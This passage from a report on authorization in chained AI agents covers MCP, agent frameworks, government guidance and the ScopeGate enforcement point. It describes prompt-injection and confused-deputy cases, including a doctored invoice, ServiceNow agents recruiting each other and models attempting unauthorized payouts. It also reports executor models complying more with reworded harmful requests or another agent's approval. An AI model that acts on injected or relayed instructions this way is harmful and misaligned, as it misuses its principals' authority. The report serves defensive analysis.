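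If C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₅ are the rates in the first, second, third and fifth rows, the overall change from a direct harmful request to a reworded one in the full pipeline splits into three parts:

C₅ − C₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (C₃ − C₂) + (C₅ − C₃)

The three parts measure the effects of the rewording, the planner's work and the note of approval, in that order. For Gemini, these were about 14, 4 and 11 percentage points, or 30 in total after rounding. GPT's overall change was zero, but only because the planner's refusals cancelled a 21-point rise from the rewording. Claude became less compliant when told that the planner had approved the task. The models did not generally obey another model more than a user.

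Rewording had the most consistent effect. Liu and colleagues added 84 attacks from existing test collections, and across all 114 attacks, rewording increased compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek. Claude's rate hardly changed. This is a problem for the invoice chain, where the forged request already looks like routine work. Even a payment model well trained to refuse crimes cannot detect a false account number from polite, plausible wording.

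The note of approval also mattered, but its effect depended on the wording. When a separate test replaced the note with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, compliance with harmful tasks fell from 60% to 13.3% for GPT and from 60% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. This change is easy to make, but the instruction is still only advice to the model, and some harmful tasks still got through.

The planner protected the executor mainly by refusing requests. In one analysis, GPT complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. The researchers suggest that a planner's steps can make a request more dangerous. The difference could also arise because the planner refused the most obviously harmful requests and let through those that any model would probably have accepted.

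These rates are rough. Two other judging models counted fewer answers as compliant, and in the original set of 30 requests, no individual effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The executors were small or older models that only wrote text and had no real tools, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Other work from 2026 suggests that an agent's surroundings strongly affect its behavior. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that lower-status agents complied with unsafe requests from higher-status agents more often than the reverse. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, including handing over 124 email records, but refused requests that looked openly suspicious. Much as with the reworded requests,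 the agents seem to have responded more to how a request looked than to whether the person making it had authority.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It placed teams of three agents in a shared workspace with a task they could not complete, and the agents typically checked their teammates' claims before acting on them. However, checking a claim in shared files is easier than checking who has the right to make a request.

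*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did each other favours outside the intended workflow. Instructing agents to send requests only through an administrator stopped the direct requests, but agents still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Telling agents what they could do for others worked better than telling them where to send requests. For the invoice chain, this suggests that a rule about which payments the assistant may make would work better than a rule that all requests must go through the accounts department.

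### The cases by missing check

Most of the cases involved more than one missing check. The table lists the missing checks that would have made the most difference. "Identity" includes checking that the holder of a credential is its rightful user, and "trust in output" means accepting text from a tool, a document or another model without checking it.

| Case | Type | Authority used | Missing check |
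|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server, 2025 | Demonstration | The user's GitHub account | Scope; trust in output |
| WhatsApp server, 2025 | Demonstration | The user's WhatsApp account | Trust in output; per-call authorization of the recipient |
| WhatsApp server's local interface, 2026 | Reported flaw | The user's WhatsApp account | Identity |
| Drift tokens, 2025 | Real theft | Access that customers had granted to Drift | Identity |
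| LiteLLM, 2026 | Real attack | LiteLLM's right to publish | Scope; identity |
| Meta's support tool, 2026 | Real takeovers | Meta's power to reset passwords | Per-call authorization |
| ServiceNow agents, 2025 | Demonstration | The administrator's rights | Per-call authorization; trust in output |
| ServiceNow impersonation, 2025 | Reported flaw, since patched | The impersonated user's rights | Identity |

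Only the demonstrations exploited trust in output. The three real attacks succeeded because credentials were stolen or a system failed to compare two email addresses, and none required hidden instructions in a document or message. This is a reason for a company with limited time to fix credentials and per-call checks first.

Losses from prompt injection may go unrecognized, so a lack of reported cases is not a good reason to dismiss it. Researchers publish demonstrations of it because they look for it, whereas stolen tokens and hijacked accounts come to light when victims complain or the law requires a notice. If an assistant paid a forged invoice, the company might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never examine what the assistant had read.

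## Written security requirements from governments and standards bodies, 2025 and 2026

By May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in five countries had published advice that covers most of the checks missing from these cases. OWASP has also published lists of risks for agents and for MCP servers, and a catalogue of requirements written for testers. Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it is too general to test.

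### The NSA's information sheet on MCP

The NSA (2026) published its information sheet on MCP on 20 May, with advice for organisations that use the protocol "in high-stakes or production environments". Its main finding is that MCP was released with a "flexible and underspecified design", much as early web protocols were. This gave developers freedom but left them to work out how to use the protocol safely. The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

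Access control is the clearest example. A developer can set up every part of an MCP system to handle data without it. According to the NSA, many implementations leave out authentication, and those that include it often don't distinguish reading a record from changing or deleting it. MCP also gave components no way to exchange role-based permissions (permissions that come with a job, such as accounts clerk) when they connected. The office assistant therefore had no standard way to tell the lookup model's server which invoices the employee may see.

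The NSA calls one result "unverified task propagation", meaning tasks pass between components without proper validation of their origin, scope or intent. All three hops of the invoice chain have this problem to some degree.

Developers can also make a safe server unsafe by reusing it. In the NSA's example, someone sets up a weather server without restrictions, and it later handles sensitive data about people or assets at the same location. Tymshare's compiler became unsafe in a similar way when the company gave it a new permission without changing its code.

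The NSA objects that MCP relies on bearer tokens without specifying how to refresh them, revoke them or prevent their reuse. Some drafts recommended that tokens expire, but the core specification did not require it. A thief could therefore use the office assistant's token for as long as the payment company accepted it. MCP also doesn't ensure that a request sent twice has the same effect as a request sent once, so a repeated payment request could pay the invoice twice unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

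Once a user has approved a server, it can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further approval, and the user may never find out. The WhatsApp demonstration exploited this gap. Some implementations also have no way to record approvals as rules.

Many implementations keep minimal logs or none. The NSA recommends recording every call with its exact values, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. With such logs, an investigator could trace a wrong account number back to the lookup model's answer, but only after the money had been sent.

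The NSA's most important advice for chains is that each "output must be treated as untrusted input to the next phase", even if it comes from a component that somebody has already vetted. The NSA suggests limits on length and frequency, scans for forbidden keywords and hidden instructions, and rules specific to the application. The doctored account number is short, looks ordinary and contains no instruction, so only an application-specific rule, such as checking it against the finance department's approved list, would catch it.

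The NSA also advises developers to block or restrict the forwarding of values between components if their source is unclear or a user may have supplied them. This recommendation fits the invoice better, since the account number came from the supplier and the software should not simply copy it into a payment request. But to follow the advice, the software needs a record of where the number came from, which MCP's labels don't provide.

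The NSA also recommends signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time. A signature would show the payment service that the office assistant sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but it would not help if the assistant asked for the wrong payment.

A company can test some of this advice immediately, for example by scanning its network for MCP servers that accept connections without a login, as the NSA suggests. Other parts, such as "strict resource and permission boundaries", can't be tested until someone writes the boundaries down. The NSA is responsible for issuing security specifications for US national security systems and the defence industry, but nobody has to follow the recommendations in this sheet before putting an MCP server online.

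### How the July 2026 revision affects the NSA's criticisms

The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of MCP. Two months after the sheet appeared, the protocol's maintainers released the revision that removed sessions.

| The NSA's point in May 2026 | After the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| The protocol does not tie a session to an identity. | Sessions are gone. Servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity, but tying each handle to a user is only a SHOULD. |
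| Authorization is optional. | Unchanged. |
| The protocol does not require tokens to expire or specify how to revoke them. | The main changes to authorization concern client registration and the identity of the authorization server, so this criticism still seems to apply. |
| Approval depends on the developer. | Mostly unchanged. There SHOULD still be a human who can deny calls. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is working on a client's request. |
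| Developers decide what to log. | Standard labels make it easier to trace a request from one component to another, but they do not amount to an audit log. |

The first change addresses the NSA's criticism more in form than in substance, because developers still decide whether to make the connection to a user.

### The joint guidance of April 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents in general and goes further on identity and delegation than the NSA's sheet. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with agencies from the United States (including the NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

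One of its hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the invoice chain. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool connected to the procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

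Their remedy for excessive privilege includes checking identity and authorization while the system runs, through "a centralised policy decision point for each request", meaning a component that decides whether to allow an action. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation applied to agents, and it is much stricter than anything MCP requires. A tester could withdraw a permission mid-task and see whether the next call fails. The decision point would still allow the doctored payment unless the company had given it a rule about accounts.

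The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Agents should prove who they are on every call to another agent or a service, and the organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent or key not in it. These are good requirements because a tester can check that the system refuses a call made with an unregistered key. They would let the lookup model's server recognise the office assistant. A registry is harder to use at the third hop, where another company runs the payment service and would have to accept the first company's entries.

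The agencies overstate one benefit of mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. They recommend it "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having made a request. Mutual TLS identifies the two sides to each other during a connection, but it leaves no signed record of each request. The agencies' separate recommendation to sign authorised commands would do more to provide that record.

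The guidance also covers delegation, which MCP and A2A largely leave to developers. Organisations should prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain records who passed authority to whom, and one would have been useful when ServiceNow's agents recruited each other. The wording does not make clear whether an expiry time and a record can replace approval or whether delegation needs all three, so a tester would have to settle this before testing.

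The agencies advise organisations to check where each third-party component comes from and to allow only approved versions of approved tools. LiteLLM had not specified a fixed version of its security scanner, so it would not have met the advice on versions. The agencies also recommend a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Expedia's 2023 plugin description, which used the word "ALWAYS", is an example of such language.

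The agencies' advice on approvals is mixed. They sensibly want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest that several agents approve the action, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents gives little protection if they all read the same falsified invoice. Elsewhere the agencies recommend confirming critical details against multiple sources, which would work better if one of the sources were the finance department's list.

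The agencies' strictest advice is to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Paying a 9,000-euro invoice is hardly low-risk, so a company that followed this advice would not connect the office assistant to the payment service. The agencies still include controls for high-stakes actions, presumably because they expect many organisations to use agentic AI for riskier tasks than they recommend.

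The guidance consists of recommendations, and its disclaimer describes the material as general. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it but did not require them to. The agencies say "the immaturity of relevant standards" is one of the things that make agents riskier.

### OWASP's lists for agents and MCP

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts and practitioners. The list includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (Giskard, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises identity and privilege abuse as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. Communication between agents now has its own entry, whereas misplaced trust between plugins was only one point in OWASP's 2023 entry on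 plugin design.

In a post about the list, OWASP (2025) links several entries to known cases and gives the GitHub MCP demonstration as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability. This is a strange choice, because Invariant Labs had found no flaw in the server's code. A company that took the classification literally might vet its suppliers more carefully and still be exposed to the same leak.

OWASP's MCP Top 10 is still in beta, although its entries are labelled 2025. The seventh entry covers servers, tools and agents that fail to verify identities or enforce access controls. Others cover permissions that grow over time and "shadow" servers that staff set up without the organisation's approval, often with default credentials.

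Both lists identify real problems at a hop, but a tester cannot pass or fail a server for "insufficient authentication" until someone defines sufficient authentication. OWASP similarly treats the lists for language-model applications and agents as a way to raise awareness, and has a separate document for the detailed controls. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents and a new edition of its list for language-model applications.

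### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's detailed controls are in the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which it describes as a "catalogue of testable security requirements". Version 1.0 has 191 requirements across twelve chapters, with one chapter on agents and another on MCP. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels: level 1 for every AI system, level 2 for production systems and those that process personal data, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

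Requirement C9.4.3 in version 1.0 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one. A tester can ask for the schedule and check whether the credentials were replaced on time. This check would be useful for a company like LiteLLM, whose publishing credentials stayed valid for a long time. But the requirement sets no maximum time between rotations, so a company that rotates credentials every ten years could pass.

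A pre-release draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows how such requirements can apply to individual calls. OWASP changed the wording and numbering before version 1.0, so the following items are evidence of what its contributors considered testable, not quotations from the final standard:

- **Item 9.6.3** asks a tester to verify that "authorization is re-evaluated on every call", using current information about the user, the data and the risk.
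- **Item 9.6.6** applies when an agent acts for someone else. The system must check the agent's own permissions and the authority that the person delegated, "denying the action if either is insufficient".
- **Item 9.2.2** requires approval requests to show the complete details of an action, including the recipient and amount, "without truncation or transformation".

The second rule addresses the confused deputy directly. Under it, Tymshare's operating system would also have checked the customer's permission and refused to open the billing file. For agents, the result depends on how precisely the delegated authority is recorded. If the office assistant is recorded as authorized to pay supplier invoices, the doctored payment passes both checks.

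The confirmation window in the WhatsApp demonstration would have failed the third item, because it showed only the start of the outgoing text.

Another draft item requires that access decisions be made by application logic or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself". This turns Muruaga's argument against putting controls in the model's instructions into a requirement that an auditor can check. The draft also requires the system to pass on a protected record of the user and the permitted scope, and to enforce it at every later call. That is feasible when one company runs the whole chain. If another company runs the payment service, both need a common format for the record. Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, propose one.

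Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the final MCP chapter covers validation of the access token on each request, authorization for individual tools, and screening of tool responses for prompt injection before they reach the model. MCP makes authorization optional, but a company that adopts these requirements can no longer run a server without it and call that server compliant. Like the NSA's filters, the screening would miss a false account number.

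Beard, who works for LRQA, an assurance firm that sells security testing, argues that AI security is "becoming measurable". That is a fair description of checking whether a control is present, but whether the control is strict enough often depends on a schedule, scope or list that the company chooses.

OWASP cannot require anyone to use the standard, but it suggests that buyers refer to specific requirements when they evaluate suppliers. The company in the example could make meeting those requirements a condition of its contract with the lookup model's supplier. This is probably the most practical use of the standard for now, because it gives the supplier a reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall only on its customer.

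### NIST, ETSI and European law

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Laws and official standards could apply more widely, but the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act do not specify what a tool, service or model must check when another model calls it.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents in February 2026. It proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and asked for comments, but set no requirements for developers. Federal agencies must already follow NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes access enforcement and least privilege. Those controls apply to an agency's chained systems, but they do not specify how one AI agent should check another's authority.

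The joint guidance lists a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, as a further resource. The standard requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function. This applies to a hop, but it covers the permissions a company grants in advance, not the check on each call. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

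The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The system in David C's example, which scores job applications, would probably count as high-risk, but an assistant that pays invoices normally would not. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem more directly. It requires manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU to protect those products against unauthorised access with appropriate controls, such as authentication. Most of its duties also start in December 2027. A company that sells an MCP server as a product could then have a legal duty to control access to it, but a service offered only online would generally fall outside the Act unless a product depends on it. "Appropriate" is about as open to interpretation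 as MCP's "proper access controls", and the Act does not expressly require the lookup model's server to find out which employee a request is for.

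## Why agent frameworks still leave the check out: the audits of 2026

Many developers build chains with an agent framework, a software library that gives the model its list of tools, reads the calls it produces and runs them. No law or protocol requires a framework to check whether a call is allowed. Two audits of popular frameworks in 2026 found that, with default settings, they generally run calls without this check.

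### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

Suppose the finance department lets the office assistant pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, and only to accounts on its approved list. The assistant reads a doctored invoice and calls the payment tool, which it is allowed to use, to send 9,000 euros to an account that is not on the list.

Tool exposure means deciding which tools a model can call, which a developer typically does once, when setting up the assistant. Per-call authorization means checking each call, with its actual values, before it runs. Tool exposure doesn't stop the 9,000-euro payment, because the assistant is supposed to have the payment tool, and neither does a format check such as OpenAI's strict mode. Per-call authorization would stop the payment, but only if the software has the finance department's limit and list.

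In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls tool exposure "capability gating". The name is a little confusing, because a capability in Hardy's sense would cover a particular account, while the payment tool accepts any account number. Mellafe Zuvic argues that if a framework checks only the tool's name and the format, the model supplies both the action and the permission for it. An attacker who influences the model's output can then use the company's authority, as the customer did with Tymshare's compiler.

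### The audit of three toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, read the public source code of three toolkits in June 2026:

- LangChain, together with LangGraph, its companion library for running agents
- LlamaIndex, a similar open-source library
- the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to the payment company Stripe

The aim was to find out whether each toolkit checks a call's actual values against a rule before running it, and refuses calls that fail. All three toolkits restricted which tools a model could call, but none checked the values by default.

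When a model calls a tool, LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the inputs, and run it. Developers can attach functions that are notified of each call, but these are for monitoring and cannot reliably block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event.

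Stripe's toolkit has two limits, a list of permitted actions and the permissions of the key that the developer supplies. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends keys with narrow permissions to control what an agent can do, and Stripe says the toolkit's available tools depend on those permissions. This is sensible, but it only controls which tools are exposed to the model. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model specifies.

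Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the consequence in LangChain, using a mock merchant payment system. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the model's output in advance instead of using a live model. The output was a call to change the merchant's payout account to one the merchant had not approved. LangChain ran the call, and the mock system recorded the new account. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

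The demonstration shows that the framework has no default check to stop such a call. Because the call was scripted, it does not show how often a real model would make one. Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live service or examine the software on Stripe's own servers, and does not describe the findings as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The toolkits behave as their makers intended, and the developer of each application is responsible for the missing check.

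### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each call. It is called ScopeGate, uses no language model, and takes each call through five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses any tool that the company's policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** If the policy restricts a value, such as an account number, the value must be on the approved list.
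3. **Money ceiling.** The amount a must be a finite number with 0 ≤ a ≤ the ceiling for that tool.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy demands it, a call must come with a key that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate refuses the call if the key is missing.
5. **Default deny.** A call runs only if it has passed every stage, and ScopeGate treats any error as a refusal.

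The doctored payment would fail at the second stage. Even with a correct account number, it would fail at the third, because 9,000 euros is over the limit.

People have to write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic rules out using any model output to write it, even in advance, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy. In the invoice chain, the approved list would offer no protection if the lookup model could add accounts to it.

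The fifth stage checks less than its name suggests, because in the published algorithm ScopeGate checks a value only if the policy contains a rule for it. If the finance department lists the payment tool but forgets to restrict the account number, ScopeGate will accept any account.

### What 48, 29 and 10 trials can show

ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to get around it, using altered spellings, wrong data types, unusual amounts and missing keys. The tests had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling.

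In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds, and ScopeGate gave it a reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small numbers. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

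p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit is about 10% for the 29 attempts and about 26% for the ten legitimate calls, so ScopeGate could still wrongly refuse one legitimate call in five. Even these limits are generous to ScopeGate, because all 29 attempts came from one attacker that was learning as it went. No such percentage makes sense for the 48 calls, which were chosen by hand. Mellafe Zuvic also warns that the zeros apply only to these tests and do not prove that nobody can get around the system.

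But ScopeGate follows fixed rules, so reading the rules is a better way to judge it than counting trials. It will refuse an unlisted account every time. The tests don't show whether a real company would keep its policy complete and up to date. A genuine new supplier would go unpaid until somebody added its account to the list, and ten prepared calls can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

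### The comparison of four frameworks

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi published a comparison that also covered several agents working together. Their company, VotalAI, benefits if frameworks appear to lack the controls that it sells. They considered four threats, which would look like this in the invoice chain:

- **Confused deputy.** The supplier's email gets the office assistant to misuse its access to the payment service.
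- **Token theft.** Someone copies the assistant's token and uses it from another computer.
- **Privilege escalation.** Injected text gets the assistant to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker controls the lookup model, which has access to more than this supplier's invoices.

They examined LangGraph, two other frameworks for building agents (CrewAI and AutoGen), and MCP's authorization rules.

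| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Token theft | The other three threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | Not prevented by default | Not prevented by default |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | Not prevented by default | Not prevented by default |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | Not prevented by default | Not prevented by default |
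| MCP, July 2026 version | Read the authorization rules | Partly prevented | Not prevented |

MCP did better on token theft because its optional authorization rules tie each token to one server.

The LangGraph result is the most reliable, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran the software and Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion from the code. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen come from inspection alone. Dantuluri and Sundi also used their judgment to rate MCP against eight requirements of their own, and two tables in their paper contain different ratings for replacing keys, revoking access and keeping an audit record.

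Dantuluri and Sundi also report that a "default runtime" failed against all four threats, but this was a model runtime they built themselves. They gave it one broad token shared by all its agents and let the language model decide what was permitted, so its failure was almost guaranteed. The result illustrates a bad design but does not measure how common that design is.

In November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the finding that three frameworks check which tools are exposed but not the values in a call. It cites an earlier audit for this, so it adds no new evidence. Both audits describe particular versions of the frameworks, and the defaults can change with the next release.

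### The framework makers' reply

Both audits examined the software, not its developers' reasons. Part of the explanation is in the frameworks' documentation, which shows that their makers expect the application to decide what is allowed. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to limit permissions to what the application needs, and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way they allow. If a database password permits deletion, for example, the developer should expect the model to delete data. LangChain's ready-made agent, Deep Agents, follows what LangChain calls a "trust the LLM" approach, in which developers should enforce limits in the tools or in a restricted environment rather than expect the model to restrict its own actions. Langflow, another framework, makes users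 responsible for the safety of the workflows they run and recommends a separate gateway for authentication and authorization.

This reply is partly reasonable, because LangChain cannot know which suppliers a company pays or how much an employee may spend. But a framework could require the company's developers to write a rule for every tool that moves money, and block the tool until they had done so.

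LangChain's file tools let developers write rules about which files an agent may read or change, but they allow any operation that no rule covers. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

The parts for a check already exist. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an add-on that pauses calls to chosen tools until a person approves them. The developer can make the pause depend on the call's values, so the company could pause every payment to an account outside its approved list. Strands Agents, another framework, has a similar add-on. In both cases, the developer has to know about the add-on and include it.

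The LangChain add-on applies the developer's rule again after the reviewer has answered. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This could happen if a colleague added the account to the approved list while the payment was awaiting review. LangChain warns that the rule must give the same result both times.

Products built on frameworks with weak defaults may still have checks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned their framework's authorization features and written their own. These teams evidently cared about authorization, but the figure is weak evidence about the quality of what they wrote and no evidence about teams that never considered authorization.

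The history of SQL injection is still a reason to want better defaults. According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, those attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults and methods made them rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

### Permissive protocols

MCP and A2A leave much of authorization to implementers, which helps explain why a server may accept a request without checking it, but not why frameworks also lack checks. The LangChain components that ran a model's output unchecked were already public in January 2023, almost two years before MCP appeared. A framework can also call an ordinary function in the same program without a connection protocol. A stricter protocol would help with calls between companies, but LangChain would still have run the scripted payout change.

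### The model's judgment in place of a check

*Before the Tool Call* describes how the decision to run a tool call is now left to the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and to whatever checks the application's developers have improvised. Developers may rely on the model because it often refuses such requests.

Mellafe Zuvic summarizes tests of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as a requirement of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. A developer who tested an assistant with the best model and then switched to a cheaper one could lose much of the protection against such injections without changing any other code.

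These were attempts in a closed test environment, not successful thefts. All the attacks came from one researcher, and some flagship models also did badly, so the averages are only a rough guide. In a smaller test closer to the invoice example, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o-mini ran a mock payment assistant and received a fake request that looked like a routine update from finance. Each model attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials.

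Better training would improve these figures, but David C argues that it cannot make the model a reliable check. Training a model to put its developers' instructions first, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks harder but does not create a boundary that software can rely on. Filters for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the text.

Brauchler (2025) argued in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text it receives. This is close to Willison and Bista's rule.

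A company might reasonably use a model to read invoices if the model makes fewer mistakes than its accounts staff, who also fall for forged invoices. A lower error rate is a weaker argument for removing the check on payments, since companies set payment limits even for employees they trust. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

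This explains why the check is needed better than it explains why it is missing. Muruaga found that many deployments put their controls in the model's instructions, which suggests that some developers treat the model's judgment as a safeguard. But LangChain's documentation advises against this, so these developers cannot simply be following the framework makers' advice.

### The user's identity gets lost

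A tool cannot check an employee's permissions without identifying the employee. The shared broad token that Dantuluri and Sundi criticise can hide the employee's identity, but they modelled a default runtime themselves, so their work is not strong evidence of how common such tokens are.

Stripe's documentation gives a more concrete example. A platform that handles payments for many merchants may want an agent to work on one merchant's account. Stripe's MCP server does not support user logins for this, so the platform has to use its own key and name the merchant's account in the request. Stripe can then identify the platform and the merchant's account, but the key does not identify the person who asked.

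Losing the user's identity across several hops makes it harder to authorize each call, but it does not explain why the check is missing at the first hop. An application that has just logged an employee in can identify the employee, yet the audited toolkits still did not compare the payment with that employee's limits. Identifying the user is also not enough. ServiceNow's agents could copy the restricted ticket because they worked under a known administrator's rights.

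### Free text is hard to write rules for

ScopeGate's rules suit account numbers and amounts, which a company can list or limit to a range. They are harder to apply to a one-sentence request to the lookup model or an email to a customer that may run to several paragraphs, because nobody can list every acceptable message in advance. The company could restrict an email's recipients and attachments, but a permitted recipient could still receive a confidential figure in the text.

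There is little direct evidence that this difficulty has kept developers from adding checks. One hint is that researchers have tried to automate the work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts and updates rules about tools and their values. Ordinary software then checks each call against those rules, and a change that would widen the agent's permissions requires approval.

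Mellafe Zuvic would not accept this arrangement, because a model would write part of the policy. The objection is strongest if the model drafts rules after reading outside text, such as the supplier's email. Progent's approval step reduces the danger only if the person approving understands what the new rule permits. A company with hundreds of tools may still prefer reviewed drafts to no rules.

The difficulty of writing rules for free text cannot fully explain the missing checks. The toolkits also did not check payment amounts and account numbers, which are among the easiest values to write rules for.

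### Each supplier covers its own part

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, says that model developers, deployers and users share responsibility for agent security. This is true, but some checks can be missed if nobody decides who does each one.

Stripe is a good example of how much one supplier can do. By default, its *Treasury for agents* requires a person to approve any agent action that moves real money. *Set up two-party approvals* describes Stripe's default approval rules for refunds, payouts and outgoing payments that an agent requests with a key labelled for agents. Customers can set an amount above which a refund needs approval, have Stripe block an action entirely, or delete the default rules. Stripe also announced that from December 2026 its MCP server would stop accepting keys without the agent label, which removes an easy way to bypass those rules.

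None of this contradicts the June audit, since Mellafe Zuvic examined the public toolkit, not Stripe's servers. The toolkit may forward a call without checking it, but Stripe may still hold the payment for approval. A supplier that handles money has an obvious incentive to add such a check, an incentive that the operator of the lookup model lacks.

But Stripe can check only what reaches it, so it can't tell whether another company's server supplied the account number. It advises customers to turn on tool approval in their own software too, and to be careful when combining its MCP server with others because of prompt injection. Its example conditions for approval cover the amount, who is acting and how often, but not whether the payee is on the customer's approved list, so the person approving the payment still has to know the right account number. Stripe can also require approval when somebody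 changes a bank account, which is close to what Mellafe Zuvic's scripted call did, but that rule is not among the defaults for agents.

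## What a chain-of-trust model would have to specify

A payment service such as Stripe could check more if the office assistant's request included proof of who had authorized the payment and within what limits. A chain-of-trust model is a set of rules for creating that proof, passing it from one system to the next, and checking it before acting on the request.

A chain-of-trust model would have to require a separate access decision at each boundary, rather than a single check at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else.

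### The eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from the four threats in their comparison of frameworks. Here they are in plain words, with the failure that each one addresses:

1. Every component can prove that its authority goes back to a grant from a person. Otherwise the lookup model cannot distinguish a request from the employee's assistant from a stranger's.
2. Authority can get narrower when one component passes it to another, but never wider. This is attenuation. Without it, an agent that should only read tickets can get another agent to change them, as in the ServiceNow demonstration.
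3. A credential works only for the program that received it. Otherwise a thief can use a copy somewhere else, as happened with Drift's tokens.
4. Credentials expire soon. Otherwise a thief has a long time to use them.
5. The system replaces keys and secrets automatically. Otherwise somebody who steals a key can keep using it to get new credentials, however soon each one expires.
6. When a person withdraws permission, every component that relies on it finds out quickly. Otherwise the lookup model could go on reading invoices after the employee has stopped the assistant.
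7. Records show on whose authority each sensitive action took place, and nobody can alter them unnoticed. This doesn't stop an attack, but investigators need it to trace one.
8. Ordinary software outside the model decides what to allow. Otherwise an email that takes over the model also takes over the decision.

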